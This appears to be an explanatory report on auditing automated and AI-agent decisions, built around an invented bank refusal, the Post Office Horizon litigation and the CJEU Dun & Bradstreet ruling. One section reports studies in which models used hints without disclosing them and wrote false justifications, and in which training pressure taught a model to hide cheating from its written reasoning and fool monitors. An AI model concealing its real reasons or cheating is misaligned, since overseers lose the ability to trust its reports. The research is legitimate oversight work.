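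The same design offers a way to fill in the last row of the table. Each task carries an object that lists the organisation, the user, the user's role, the tools the agent may use and when the permission expires. If the object is missing, the software denies access. Fatouros and colleagues have not validated the design in production.

### Why the same request can get a different answer

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a score, z, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

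pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of token. Suppose the only candidates are "refuse", with a score of 2.0, and "approve", with 1.9. The software picks "refuse" 52.5 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, and 73 per cent of the time at 0.1. At zero, it takes the token with the highest score, so in theory the answer should always be the same, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains.

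In practice the scores themselves can shift slightly, because of the same rounding effects that can change a need score on newer hardware. With language models, these effects can also depend on other customers' requests, because providers process many requests together. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that the same prompt sent twice may get different answers only because the provider grouped it with different requests. If "refuse" and "approve" are almost tied, a tiny shift can change which word the model picks, and the rest of its answer builds on that word.

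*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured these shifts on several types of graphics processor and found them negligible for tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1, but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. An answer that the model overwhelmingly favours is therefore fairly stable. When two tokens are nearly tied, the choice between them may affect only the wording, such as "but" or "however", and leave the decision unchanged.

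*Same Request, Different Answer* isolated another cause of differing outputs, the reuse of stored intermediate results. To save time, servers keep these results after processing the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when a later request begins the same way. The experiment ran 80 tasks in which a model used tools over several turns, with temperature zero, a fixed seed and one request at a time. With reuse switched off, repeated runs matched in every token and every reported probability in all ten configurations.

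Switching reuse on often changed the output. Qwen2.5-7B gave a different output in 37.4 per cent of tasks when the software stored the model's internal numbers in 16 bits, and in 82.5 per cent when it compressed them to four bits. With four-bit compression, two runs could also produce different outputs even when both had reuse switched on, because the server still held material from earlier requests. This affected between 20.0 and 28.7 per cent of tasks, depending on their order.

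These figures include any difference in the output, so they don't measure how often a decision about a person would change. A separate test on school mathematics problems comes closer to measuring that. Some answers went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable change in overall accuracy. A bank could test its agent every month, get the same average accuracy each time and never notice that individual customers were getting different answers.

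If the bank runs the model itself, it can switch off reuse for important decisions, but this is expensive. An evaluation cited in the paper found that reuse cut the cost of agents' work by 41 to 80 per cent. Otherwise the bank can record how many tokens the server reused, which one of the two server programs in the experiment reported with every answer. The bank could then tell that reuse occurred, but it would also need the server's stored material to replay the decision exactly.

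### Replaying many times

A single replay of an agent's decision proves little if the answer varies. A reviewer can instead run the stored prompt many times with the saved tool results. Suppose the bank runs Berg's request 100 times with the September page and gets 97 refusals, then 100 times with the October page and gets four. The outdated page made a refusal much more likely, even though the answer varied in both sets of runs.

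Another customer's request might produce 55 refusals and 45 approvals when run 100 times. The record of the original refusal could then be accurate even though the refusal was largely a matter of luck. This is a good reason to have a person make a new decision.

### When the provider retires the model

The bank can run these tests only while it has access to the model. Suppose the provider withdraws the October model in January and the ombudsman hears Berg's complaint in March. The ombudsman can still read the prompt, the policy page, the tool results and the answer, which is enough to find the outdated page. But nobody can measure how often the old model would have refused her if it had been given the correct page, because running the request on its successor would only produce a new decision from a different model.

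*Stochastic CHAOS* warns that providers may also replace a model with a new version under the same name without announcing it. It adds that OpenAI returns a field called "system_fingerprint" to help users track such changes. As with a hash, the bank can't recover the old model from this field.

Before signing a contract, the bank could ask the provider to keep each version available until the deadline for complaints has passed. It could also use a model whose files it can download. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored in 16 bits each, takes up about 14 gigabytes, so the main cost would again be keeping old software and hardware working.

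If the bank can do neither, it should test all open complaints when the provider announces the withdrawal and store the results. Complaints that arrive later will have no such tests, so the record should give the withdrawal date, and the bank should be ready to let an officer decide without the model.

### Prompts and responses in a provenance graph

The W3C's PROV standard can represent an agent's work, but its basic types do not distinguish a prompt from any other piece of data. Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, add types for AI agents, their tools, each call to a model, the prompt, the model and the response. In simplified notation, part of Berg's graph would be:

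```
wasAssociatedWith(assessRequest, pauseAgent)
used(assessRequest, accountData)
wasInformedBy(assessRequest, modelCall3)

used(modelCall3, prompt3)
used(modelCall3, octoberModel)
wasGeneratedBy(response3, modelCall3)
wasAttributedTo(response3, pauseAgent)

wasGeneratedBy(recommendation, assessRequest)
```

The relation "wasInformedBy" links two activities, such as a tool's assessment of a person's request and the model call the tool relied on. A reviewer who doubts the resulting recommendation can trace it to the exact prompt and response.

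The software captures this automatically once programmers mark each tool and route model calls through a wrapper. The wrapper stores the prompt, the response, and model details such as name, provider and temperature. The first version records only a name and an identifier for the agent itself, although the design allows for tool versions and other settings.

Souza and colleagues demonstrated it on a workflow imitating one under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where a 3D printer makes metal parts. After each layer, GPT-4o chooses how to print the next one, so an early error can spread through the whole part. They evaluated it with five example queries, such as where faulty data originated and what it affected. The results show that the graph can hold the answers, but the live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still unfinished.

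Some questions about an agent's work need more than a record of what it used. Suppose Berg's sick note says she can return to work in January, and the agent writes that she has no prospect of returning. PROV can record that the model received the note, but according to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of the field, it does not directly express that evidence supports or contradicts a claim. Somebody has to compare the note with the agent's statement, so an arrow marked "contradicts" records a judgement that may be wrong.

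### TRACE and records of an argument

*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a record of the argument behind an agent's action. The record contains the claim, the kind of reasoning the claim requires, the evidence, the tests applied, what failed, what is missing and a verdict. Under the proposal, the system may make no lasting change without such a record. At Berg's bank, the software could not send a refusal until the record had a verdict that allowed it.

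Their main example is a flood rescue. A predictive model gives a route a high probability of working, but its own measures show that the situation is unlike those in its training data. The system records a decision to defer the plan and request a drone observation. After the observation arrives, the system adds a revised claim to the record without deleting the first and approves a different route.

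In Berg's case, the claim would be that she does not qualify for a pause, and the evidence would be the policy page. If the bank required a check that the page was current and that check was missing, the verdict would be "defer". Without that requirement, the record could look complete even if it relied on the September page. More generally, Brandes notes that TRACE's checks test whether fields are consistent, not whether they are true. Brandes also finds that TRACE has no field for how to challenge the outcome, which Berg would need.

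Chang and Chang describe the flood rescue as an illustration. They specify a benchmark but leave a full evaluation to future work, so there are no results yet on whether TRACE records improve decisions or help anyone review them.

### Six audit questions

*Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) compares two kinds of record on ten decisions about settings for Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many computers. Chernov's software evaluates several ways of meeting a request, removes those that break a policy, picks one, and writes a "decision artifact" that includes the rejected options. In the alternative, admission control, software receives one proposal, accepts or rejects it, and writes a log entry.

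| Audit question | Decision artefact | Admission log | What it would mean for Berg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the system admit the request? | Yes | Yes | Did the bank grant a pause? |
| Which option did it use? | Yes | No | Three months, one month or lower repayments? |
| What else did it consider? | Yes | No | Did it consider lower repayments at all? |
| Why did it reject each alternative? | Yes | Yes | Why not one month? |
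| Was a permitted alternative available? | Yes | No | Did the policy allow any kind of help? |
| Can a reader re-derive the choice? | Yes | No | Does the outcome follow from the recorded ranking? |

The artefact contained answers to six questions and the log to two. Chernov wrote both the questions and the software, and three of the four questions that the log could not answer are about a choice between options, which admission control never involves. The result therefore reflects the difference between the two tasks more than the quality of the logs.

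The re-derivation test succeeded for all ten decisions, but it checks only that the system chose the highest-ranked option that the artefact marks as permitted. It would still succeed if the software had wrongly marked an option as forbidden.

A perfect score also did not rule out large gaps. Chernov shows one artefact that was supposed to contain seven items. Three are complete, three are partial, and the snapshot of the circumstances is missing. In Berg's case, the record could list every rejected option but not the account balance. The experiment did not measure how the software generates the options, the step a bank would be most likely to give to a language model.

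Still, the questions about alternatives are worth using here. A customer who asks for a three-month pause may be entitled to something smaller, and an ordinary record of a refusal won't show whether the agent checked for that.

None of these proposals includes a test on real decisions about benefits, job applications, insurance claims or visas. The closest case, the payment hold in the example by Fatouros and colleagues, is invented. An agency that adopts one of these designs would have to find out for itself whether its caseworkers and tribunals can use the records.

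### Whether written reasoning gives the model's reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the bank stores this text, it has an account of the decision written before anyone complained, which courts value when they review human decisions. But the account can leave out a factor that changed the model's answer.

In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to exam questions and checked whether models mentioned using them. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where it used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often wrote false justifications and did not mention the hint.

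Both models are old, and the measure may be too strict. Exame also reports on July 2026 work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, which found that a hint can influence a model's written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful under other measures. A human officer swayed by a colleague's remark may likewise record only the arguments that the remark brought to mind.

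A model's training affects what it writes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, that put pressure on a model to keep signs of cheating on tasks out of its written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the figures. Words associated with cheating became 61 per cent less frequent, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of cheating cases in which the model did not mention the cheating rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end. In a comparable run without that pressure, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant.

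OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) had reported the same kind of effect and recommended against strong pressure on what models write in their reasoning. A bank might, with good intentions, train its agent by penalising any reasoning that mentions a customer's neighbourhood. The agent might then learn to stop mentioning neighbourhoods while still taking them into account, so its records would look better but be less useful.

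Training can also make models more open about what influences their answers. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues first taught a model to acknowledge when a hint had influenced it, then trained it in settings that rewarded following hints. The model exploited a hint without acknowledging it in 6 per cent of its answers, compared with 88 per cent for a model that had skipped the first stage. The hints in the second stage were new to the model, which is encouraging, but an influence such as a customer's surname may be harder to acknowledge than a planted hint.

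Even a reviewer who knows all this can be misled by a fluent explanation. Exame describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. The checking model missed 19 per cent of the violations when it was given only the actions, and 51 per cent when it was also given the full reasoning. OpenAI did not say how many records this covered or why the result was worse with the reasoning included, and other researchers have found cases where reading the reasoning helped. Human reviewers might respond differently, but it would still be sensible for them to look at the tool calls and documents before reading the model's account of them.

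The bank should therefore keep the written reasoning as evidence and check the parts it can. Berg's agent wrote that the policy required six repayments and that she had made two. The stored page and the account lookup confirm that the model received both facts, but they do not rule out that her remark about her son also counted against her. To test that, the bank can run the request 100 times with the remark and 100 times without it, and compare the number of refusals.

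The letter to Berg needs to give reasons that the bank will defend. An officer can adopt the model's reasons after checking the policy page and the account, and the record should show that the officer checked both and adopted the reasons. If the bank only forwards the model's text, Berg can dispute the reasons it gives, but she cannot be sure they were the reasons for the refusal.

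## Whether the record is true, complete and unaltered

Anna Berg's bank wrote almost everything in her decision record, so the ombudsman has to consider whether to believe it. Somebody may have changed an entry after the software wrote it, or an event may be missing from the record. An entry may also have been false from the start, such as "identity checked: yes" when nobody had checked, and evidence that nobody altered it would not show that it was true.

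Cryptography is good at exposing later changes. It gives much less help with missing and false entries.

### Detecting a change

A log is an ordinary file, and *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll and colleagues, 2017) points out that someone can easily rewrite it to show events that never happened. Intruders often do this to hide their actions. Organisations therefore restrict access to important logs or send them to a separate system.

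A hash chain makes such changes detectable by storing with each record a hash computed from that record and the previous hash. Real hash functions are too laborious to calculate by hand, so this example uses a toy version that multiplies the previous hash by 3, adds the score in hundredths, and keeps the last two digits. The bank starts from 0 and writes three records.

| Record | Score | Calculation | Code |
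|---|---|---|---|
| D-20416 | 0.41 | 0 × 3 + 41 = 41 | 41 |
| D-20417 (Berg) | 0.64 | 41 × 3 + 64 = 187 | 87 |
| D-20418 | 0.22 | 87 × 3 + 22 = 283 | 83 |

Suppose the threshold should have been 0.65, and an employee changes Berg's recorded score from 0.64 to 0.67 to make the refusal look right. Anyone who recalculates her code now gets 90 (41 × 3 + 67 = 190) instead of the stored 87. The employee can replace the 87 with 90, but then the third code should be 92 (90 × 3 + 22 = 292), and the stored one is 83. If the employee replaces that too, the codes are 41, 90 and 92, and the chain is consistent again.

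Only someone who had kept the original 83 would notice. The bank therefore has to give its latest code to a party outside its control, such as the ombudsman or a public timestamping service. A copy on another of the bank's servers is no use if the same administrators can change both. Sending one code a night protects every earlier record, although an employee could still alter that day's records before the bank sends that night's code.

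The toy function is also too weak, because the employee could change the third applicant's score from 0.22 to 0.13 and still get 83. Nobody knows a practical way to find a substitute that keeps a SHA-256 hash the same.

A mismatch doesn't show who changed the record or what it said before, so the bank still needs backups. A chain also doesn't stop anyone from adding new false records. Solozobov describes a secure log format from 1999 that protects entries made before an intruder breaks in, but can't stop the intruder from deleting records or adding false ones afterwards.

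A digital signature adds evidence of who vouched for a record. The signer uses a secret key to compute a signature from the record's hash, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If the bank signs its own log, it can also sign a rewritten version. The credit bureau's signature on file 5590 would be stronger evidence, because the bank could not alter the date of birth in the file without invalidating the signature, and the bureau would find it hard to deny having sent the file.

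To check Berg's record against a later code in a chain, the ombudsman needs everything recorded in between. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until only one code, the root, remains. With the toy rule and four scores of 0.41, 0.64, 0.22 and 0.50, the first pair gives 41 × 3 + 64 = 187, or 87, and the second gives 22 × 3 + 50 = 116, or 16. The root is 87 × 3 + 16 = 277, or 77. To prove that Berg's 64 is in the tree, the bank supplies only the 41 and the 16. The ombudsman repeats the calculation and compares the result with the root the bank lodged that day.

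In the toy tree, the 41 reveals another applicant's score, but a real tree would supply a hash in place of the score. With 5,000 decisions in a day's tree, the proof would need 13 hashes, or 416 bytes.

Protection against tampering is still rare in AI agents' logs. *Auditable Agents* (2026) grades logs on four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Only two of the approaches it surveyed had any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

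### Committing to a rule in advance

A bank may want to keep its model secret while assuring applicants that it applies the same rule to all of them. Kroll and colleagues propose that it start with a cryptographic commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. The bank computes a short code from the model and the threshold and publishes it, for example in a newspaper. The code does not reveal the model or the threshold. Later the bank can give a court the model and an "opening key", and the court can verify that this is the model the bank committed to.

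An ordinary hash does not always keep the contents secret. An 80-year span has only about 29,000 possible dates of birth, so anyone could hash them all and find the match. A commitment can prevent this by mixing in a long random number.

For each decision, the bank would make commitments to the rule, the input data and the outcome. It would then add a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, gives the committed outcome. Such a proof convinces a reader that a statement is true without disclosing the information behind it. The proof can also cover properties of the rule, for instance that a credit score would have been the same if the applicant's gender had been different.

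If the bank had secretly used a threshold of 0.55 for Berg and 0.60 for everyone else, it could not have produced a valid proof for her under the published commitment. But a valid proof, like a matching replay, would not rule out a wrong credit file.

The bank could also commit to nonsense or destroy the opening key. A court would then know that the bank had misbehaved but not what it was hiding. Kroll and colleagues suggest that the court could assume the worst, as courts sometimes do when a party destroys evidence.

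Random choices need separate protection, because decision makers can rerun the software until they get the result they want. Recording the seed makes the final run repeatable but doesn't show how many seeds they tried first. One remedy is to compute the seed from a number the applicant writes on the form, a number the decision maker committed to beforehand, and an identifier that is hard to change, so that neither side can choose the seed alone.

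In a related design, *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (2017) uses a blockchain to let the public check secret records against secret rules and to stop anyone from backdating entries.

### What proofs cost in 2026

Commitments take little computation, but producing zero-knowledge proofs of a model's work takes a lot. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving one pass through a 13-billion-parameter language model takes about 13 minutes for a 2,048-token prompt. The agent that handled Berg's request for a repayment pause might have sent its model ten prompts of 8,000 tokens each. At the same rate, it would take almost nine hours to prove only that the model had processed those prompts correctly. Checking a finished proof takes seconds at most.

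*zkComposer* (2026) directly measured the gap between generation and proving times with a smaller model. On a machine with 192 processor cores, generating a response took 94.55 milliseconds and proving 64 tokens took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times as long.

Faster methods are appearing. In August 2026, the company Attestable announced a rate of 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion parameters on a single graphics processor. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the company had not disclosed which proof system it used, so outsiders could not examine whether someone might forge a proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes software that commits to all of a model's intermediate values with a Merkle tree, then reveals a few for checking. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds for a model with 7 billion parameters,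 compared with 388 seconds for a full proof. The drawback is that the guarantee depends on assumptions about how distinguishable models are, whereas a full proof relies on cryptographic assumptions.

*Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI models in use, found that none of the four vendors it examined offered zero-knowledge proofs as a product.

A bank's scoring model is much smaller than a language model. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites a system that proves an image classifier's result in 2.2 seconds. At that rate, proving 5,000 loan decisions a day would take about three hours of computing, and a model with 20 features should need less. However, the bank would have to run the version of the model that the proof covers. The provers that Xia and colleagues measured convert models to whole numbers or fixed-point numbers, which can slightly change a score.

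An ombudsman who is allowed to inspect the model in confidence can replay Berg's decision, so they don't need a zero-knowledge proof. Such proofs are more useful to people who will never get that access, such as applicants and journalists. For most organisations, publishing a commitment to each new version of the rules would be the better first step.

### Entries that are false or missing

A hash chain protects a false entry from alteration just as it protects a true one. If user 317 enters "called applicant, no answer" without having called, the chain will preserve the false entry and make it look more official. The telephone company's list of calls could show that no call was made.

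Missing entries are harder to find because there is nothing to examine. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe an invented firm whose agent emails documents. The firm says that a person approves every external email. The agent's log for March is signed and hash-chained, and it passes every check. It lists three emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway, which all outgoing email must pass through, lists four, so one email is missing from the agent's log.

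The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route it doesn't log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the agent's account. Zhao and colleagues would leave the question open until another record, such as an identifier of the program that sent the email, settles it.

They also prove that no amount of signing can solve the problem. Two different histories of the same month can produce identical logs. In the first, the agent sent two emails, both approved. In the second, it also sent a third that nobody approved and left it out of the log. Any method that uses only the log must give the same result for both, so it can't correctly confirm the firm's claim in the first history without wrongly confirming it in the second. Giving an outsider the latest hash doesn't help, because an email that was never logged doesn't affect the hash.

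Disproving the claim is easier, because one email without an approval is enough if the log of approvals is complete. If the server holding that log lost an hour of entries, an email might have been approved even though the log shows no approval.

The proof assumes that the second record is accurate and that the audited party can't change it. In the example, the gateway belongs to the same firm but a different team runs it, so a reviewer would have to check that the two teams are independent. Zhao and colleagues have not tested their method on real claims.

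*Hearsay* (2026) compares the log that an agent's software writes about itself with a ledger, kept by a separate process, of every request to the model and every reply. Zhao and colleagues planted 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the agent's own log detected none of them, while checking against the outside ledger detected all 28. The check had to be mechanical, because readers who were simply given the ledger did no better than before. The ledger also shows only what the model's replies were, not whether they were true.

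Berg's bank already has a second record of this kind in the credit bureau's invoices, which bill it for every file. If the bureau's April invoice lists 110,000 files and the bank's records include 109,940, 60 requests have no decision record. Some may be for applications that people withdrew, but the bank would have to account for each one. Numbering the records would not be enough, because a gap in the numbers reveals a deleted record but not one that the software never created.

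### When staff resist the record

People sometimes leave things out of the record for their own reasons. Chappidi and colleagues use the term "accountability capture" for how organisations rearrange their work to make it recordable, and the effects of doing so. Staff adapt to what the system records, sometimes by working more carefully and sometimes by avoiding being recorded.

The researchers looked for these effects in a survey. They recruited 400 professionals with experience in software development through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and used screening questions to find 100 who worked with or managed algorithmic systems. These 100 came from 21 countries, and most had five years' experience or less.

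Of the 100 respondents, 87 said their organisation automatically recorded information about its system, and 47 said it still kept some records by hand. Fifty-eight said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of these considered the change positive. Respondents reported that some colleagues had become more careful about documenting what mattered.

Twenty-three respondents said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described colleagues making "mass changes to information so that it fits their KPI [performance target] requirements" and changing it back after the audit. Sixteen per cent reported faults in their organisation's records, such as missing details and inconsistencies that nobody could reconcile.

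These figures can't show how common falsification is. Each respondent described one workplace, and an organisation that never checks its records will find no faults in them. Only 11 per cent said that outsiders had queried or challenged their records, so many faults may have gone unnoticed. The account of the audit comes from a single anonymous comment.

A tamper-evident history of changes would have exposed that trick by showing the same values changing before the audit and changing back afterwards. It would not have revealed the awkward cases that employees never entered. Punishing people for what they record could make such omissions more common. In the survey, 47 per cent said their organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance. If Berg's bank does this, user 317 has a reason not to write "I missed the second date of birth".

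### The Post Office's Horizon accounts

All three doubts about a record arose in the litigation over Horizon, the computer system the British Post Office introduced in its branches around 2000. Subpostmasters ran the branches under contract, and Fujitsu operated the system. When a branch had less cash than Horizon calculated, the Post Office held the subpostmaster responsible. According to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*, courts convicted about 1,000 people in the period that a public inquiry examined.

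People, not software, decided to prosecute the subpostmasters. They treated figures from Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, as evidence of missing money.

A group of 555 subpostmasters sued the Post Office. Mr Justice Fraser's *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019) lists the questions that the two sides agreed to put to the court. Several concerned whether the Post Office or Fujitsu could insert, edit or delete data in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge and, if so, whether Horizon logged such actions and how often they happened. The *Draft Witness Statement of Torstein Olav Godeseth*, of Fujitsu, refers to three forms of remote access: balancing transactions, privileged users and a repair tool.

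The Post Office maintained that Horizon was robust and blamed the shortfalls on carelessness, fault or crime in the branches. The court found many problems with the system and ruled for the subpostmasters, as their barristers describe in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (Green, Donnelly and colleagues, 2020).

If each subpostmaster had received a hash of the branch's accounts every evening, the subpostmaster and the Post Office could have checked whether anyone had changed the accounts later. But the hash would not have revealed errors already in the accounts when Horizon computed it. Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reports that errors in Horizon had caused the unexplained shortfalls. A perfect hash chain would have preserved those errors and might have made prosecutors more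 confident in the accounts.

Double-entry bookkeeping provides an internal check on accounts by recording every transaction twice and requiring the two entries to balance. The *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6)* (2019) quotes Robert Worden, the Post Office's IT expert, on the limits of this check. He explains that a mistake in one column upsets the balance, so a bookkeeper can find it from the books alone. But because the books are meant to describe the world, someone also has to count the cash and stock from time to time.

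Suppose a branch's system recorded one sale of an £8.40 book of stamps twice. Its records would show £16.80 more in the till and two fewer books on the shelf. The entries would balance, but a count would find £8.40 too little cash and one book too many, which suggests a duplicate entry. If the system instead recorded a customer's £100 gas payment twice, the till would be £100 short, with no extra stock to suggest why. The best evidence would be the customer's single receipt, which is outside the branch.

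The parties also disputed whether Fujitsu's charges for audit data had discouraged the Post Office from requesting it, and what data subpostmasters themselves could use to trace a shortfall. An accurate archive would have been little help to a subpostmaster if nobody consulted it before deciding to prosecute.

Missing records can also hinder redress. By early 2026 the Ministry of Justice had quashed 611 convictions under a 2024 law, according to The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from 're-traumatising' redress system* (2026). A parliamentary committee feared that incomplete records would lead the authorities to overlook many other eligible people.

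### Evidence that other people hold

The affected person often has a record that the organisation can't change. Berg still has the bank's letter of 12 May, which lists her payment history as a ground for refusal. If the bank's record now lists only her income, one of the two is wrong or incomplete.

The bank could make the letter stronger evidence by printing the decision's identifier and a hash of its record at the bottom. Berg wouldn't have to understand the hash. She could give the letter to the ombudsman, whose software would compute the hash of the record the bank produced and compare it with the printed one. Thousands of people would hold letters like hers, with hashes that no administrator at the bank could change. The hash must cover a fixed version of the record, with later corrections added separately, or every honest correction would look like tampering.

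Letters can also reveal missing records, but the ombudsman should start from the bureau's list of credit searches rather than ask the bank to choose the letters, because the bank did not write that list. If 1 per cent of the bank's decisions had no record, a random sample of 300 people from the list would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one person whose decision had no record. The ombudsman could ask each person what they had applied for and what answer they got, then look for the matching record.

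This works only if people receive a notice at the time and keep it. Danny Mekić received none when X restricted his account, so he had nothing to compare with X's later explanation.

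## What the affected person and the reviewer are shown

Anna Berg learned from the bank's letter of 12 May that her payment history and income had counted against her. That was accurate, but it didn't help her find the mistake, which was a wrong date of birth. If the bank had sent her the whole decision record instead, that date might have been on page 30, among hashes and server times.

The bank should therefore keep one record and produce several views of it.

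| | Berg | Tribunal or ombudsman | Technical expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Is this about me, and is it right? | Did the bank follow the law and its own policy? | Does the software work as the bank claims? |
| Length | One page | A case file of perhaps 30 pages | The full trace, with software to run |
| Missed payments | How many, and whose file they came from | The request to the bureau and the file it returned | The snapshot and the code that counted the payments |
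| Threshold | Her score and the cutoff | The committee's minute and the effective dates | The live setting and the unrounded score |
| The officer | Whether a person took part | What the screen showed, the time spent and any reasons | The access log for user 317 |

Software should generate all three views from the same stored record. If a clerk writes the letter separately, it may contradict the file. The letter should also list what the longer views contain, because Berg can't ask for the bank's request to the bureau if she doesn't know the bank kept it.

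### A phone contract for 10 euros a month

An Austrian dispute over a phone contract shows how much these readers' needs can differ. A mobile phone operator refused a woman, whom the courts call CK, a contract that would have cost 10 euros a month. According to the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the operator relied on an automated credit assessment by a company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

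CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic involved, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires. The company went to court, claiming that a trade secret protected anything beyond what it had already told her. It had mainly told her that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It had also told her that her credit standing was very good, which is hard to reconcile with her being refused over a payment of 10 euros a month.

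In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that the company had breached the GDPR. The company disclosed nothing more to CK after the ruling, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the company had already done enough. CK challenged that decision in Vienna's administrative court, which then had to work out exactly what information the company had to give her.

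### The expert's list

The court appointed a university professor as its expert. As the Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), the Vienna court, explains in its questions to the EU court, the expert considered four items essential:

- the personal data that the company had turned into factors, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the formula that produced her score
- the number the company had assigned to her for each factor
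- the intervals within which different data receive the same number.

Suppose a company's scorecard starts everyone at 40 points and adds points for three factors, and its phone operators refuse anyone with fewer than 70.

| Factor | Customer's data | Points | Interval | Next interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 29 | 8 | 25 to 29 | 30 to 39: 14 points |
| Years at address | 1 | 5 | 0 to 1 | 2 to 4: 11 points |
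| District | C | 12 | C only | D: 18 points |

The customer's score is 40 + 8 + 5 + 12 = 65. She can check the addition using the formula and the points. She can see from the intervals that she would have reached 71 if she had been a year older or had lived at her address a year longer.

But the company could have made the scorecard up. Suppose it really gives 18 points for her age and secretly deducts 10 because of her first name. The total is still 65, so her own case isn't enough to expose the lie, because countless formulas produce the same score.

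The expert therefore also wanted other people's scores. The company would list every score it had calculated by the same method and supplied to clients in the six months before and after CK's, and say when and to whom it had supplied each one. If there were fewer than 100, it would extend the period. It would then document 100 cases as fully as CK's, or ask the court to choose a smaller number, but at least 25. The company would have to explain any score that didn't fit the formula. If the documents raised doubts about the formula, an expert would get access to the company's systems.

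In the invented example, another 29-year-old in district C who has also lived at her address for one year, but has a different first name, would have a real score of 75. The disclosed scorecard gives 65, so the company would have to explain the 10-point difference.

### Why a formula is not enough

In February 2025, the CJEU held that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not satisfy this right, because these are not concise and intelligible. A company must explain the processing even if it is complex. The court suggested it could be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result.

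CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss legal commentary, calls this a good method. For Berg, the short account might look like this:

```
Decision D-20417, 12 May 2026
Loan of 8,000 euros: refused

Main reason:     2 missed payments in the past two years
Where from:      credit file 5590, Anna Berg, born 17 November 1968
Your result:     estimated risk 0.64; we refuse above 0.60
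What if:         with no missed payments, 0.38, below our limit
Who decided:     software recommended refusal; an officer confirmed
If this is wrong: write to the complaints office
You can ask for: all the data we used, our request to the credit
                 bureau, the lending policy, the officer's entries
```

The expert and the EU court appear to disagree about the formula because the expert listed what someone needs to check the company's account, while the EU court described what an ordinary person needs to understand it. A company could meet the EU court's standard with a clear explanation that is false. To detect that, a reviewer needs the formula, the assigned values and perhaps the comparison cases.

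Under the judgment, people can also check the accuracy of the data about themselves through their general right of access, which is separate from the right to an explanation. If Dun & Bradstreet had sent the operator a worse profile than the one it described to CK, she was entitled to see the profile it sent and to learn why the two differed.

### Trade secrets and closed inspection

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would endanger a trade secret. The EU court held that a country can't decide the outcome in advance. A company that claims the information contains a trade secret or other people's data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see.

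This is a large change from 2014, when Germany's highest civil court ruled, under older data protection law, that a credit bureau could keep secret its score formula, the weights and the way it formed comparison groups (Blasek, 2025). The court put the bureau's interest in secrecy ahead of people's interest in transparency.

Closed inspection lets an independent person examine the whole formula without revealing it to competitors, but the affected person can't comment on material she hasn't seen. A judge who read Berg's file in private might find the arithmetic correct and have no reason to suspect that the missed payments belonged to someone else, which Berg would know at once.

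The Vienna court looked for a template in the EU directive on trade secrets, under which a court can limit access to a small group that must include at least one person from each side and that side's lawyers. Those rules were written for lawsuits over the misuse of secrets, but a similar arrangement would let Berg's own expert examine the model under a duty of confidentiality. At a minimum, the judge could tell her, without revealing any of the weights, what the inspection covered and what it found, for example that the formula reproduced her score and those of 25 other applicants.

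*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the judgment, points out that consumers still have no direct right to learn how much weight each item carries. It describes disclosure to an authority as a first step.

Even in a simple case, showing a person the record can reveal someone else's data. If the bank shows Berg file 5590, she learns that another Anna Berg missed two payments. The bank can limit the intrusion by giving her the date of birth and the number of missed payments in the file, but not the lenders' names.

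### What happened in Austria afterwards

The EU court only interprets the law, so CK's case went back to Vienna. It is unclear what the Vienna court eventually ordered the company to give her. Other Austrian decisions show how the ruling has worked in practice.

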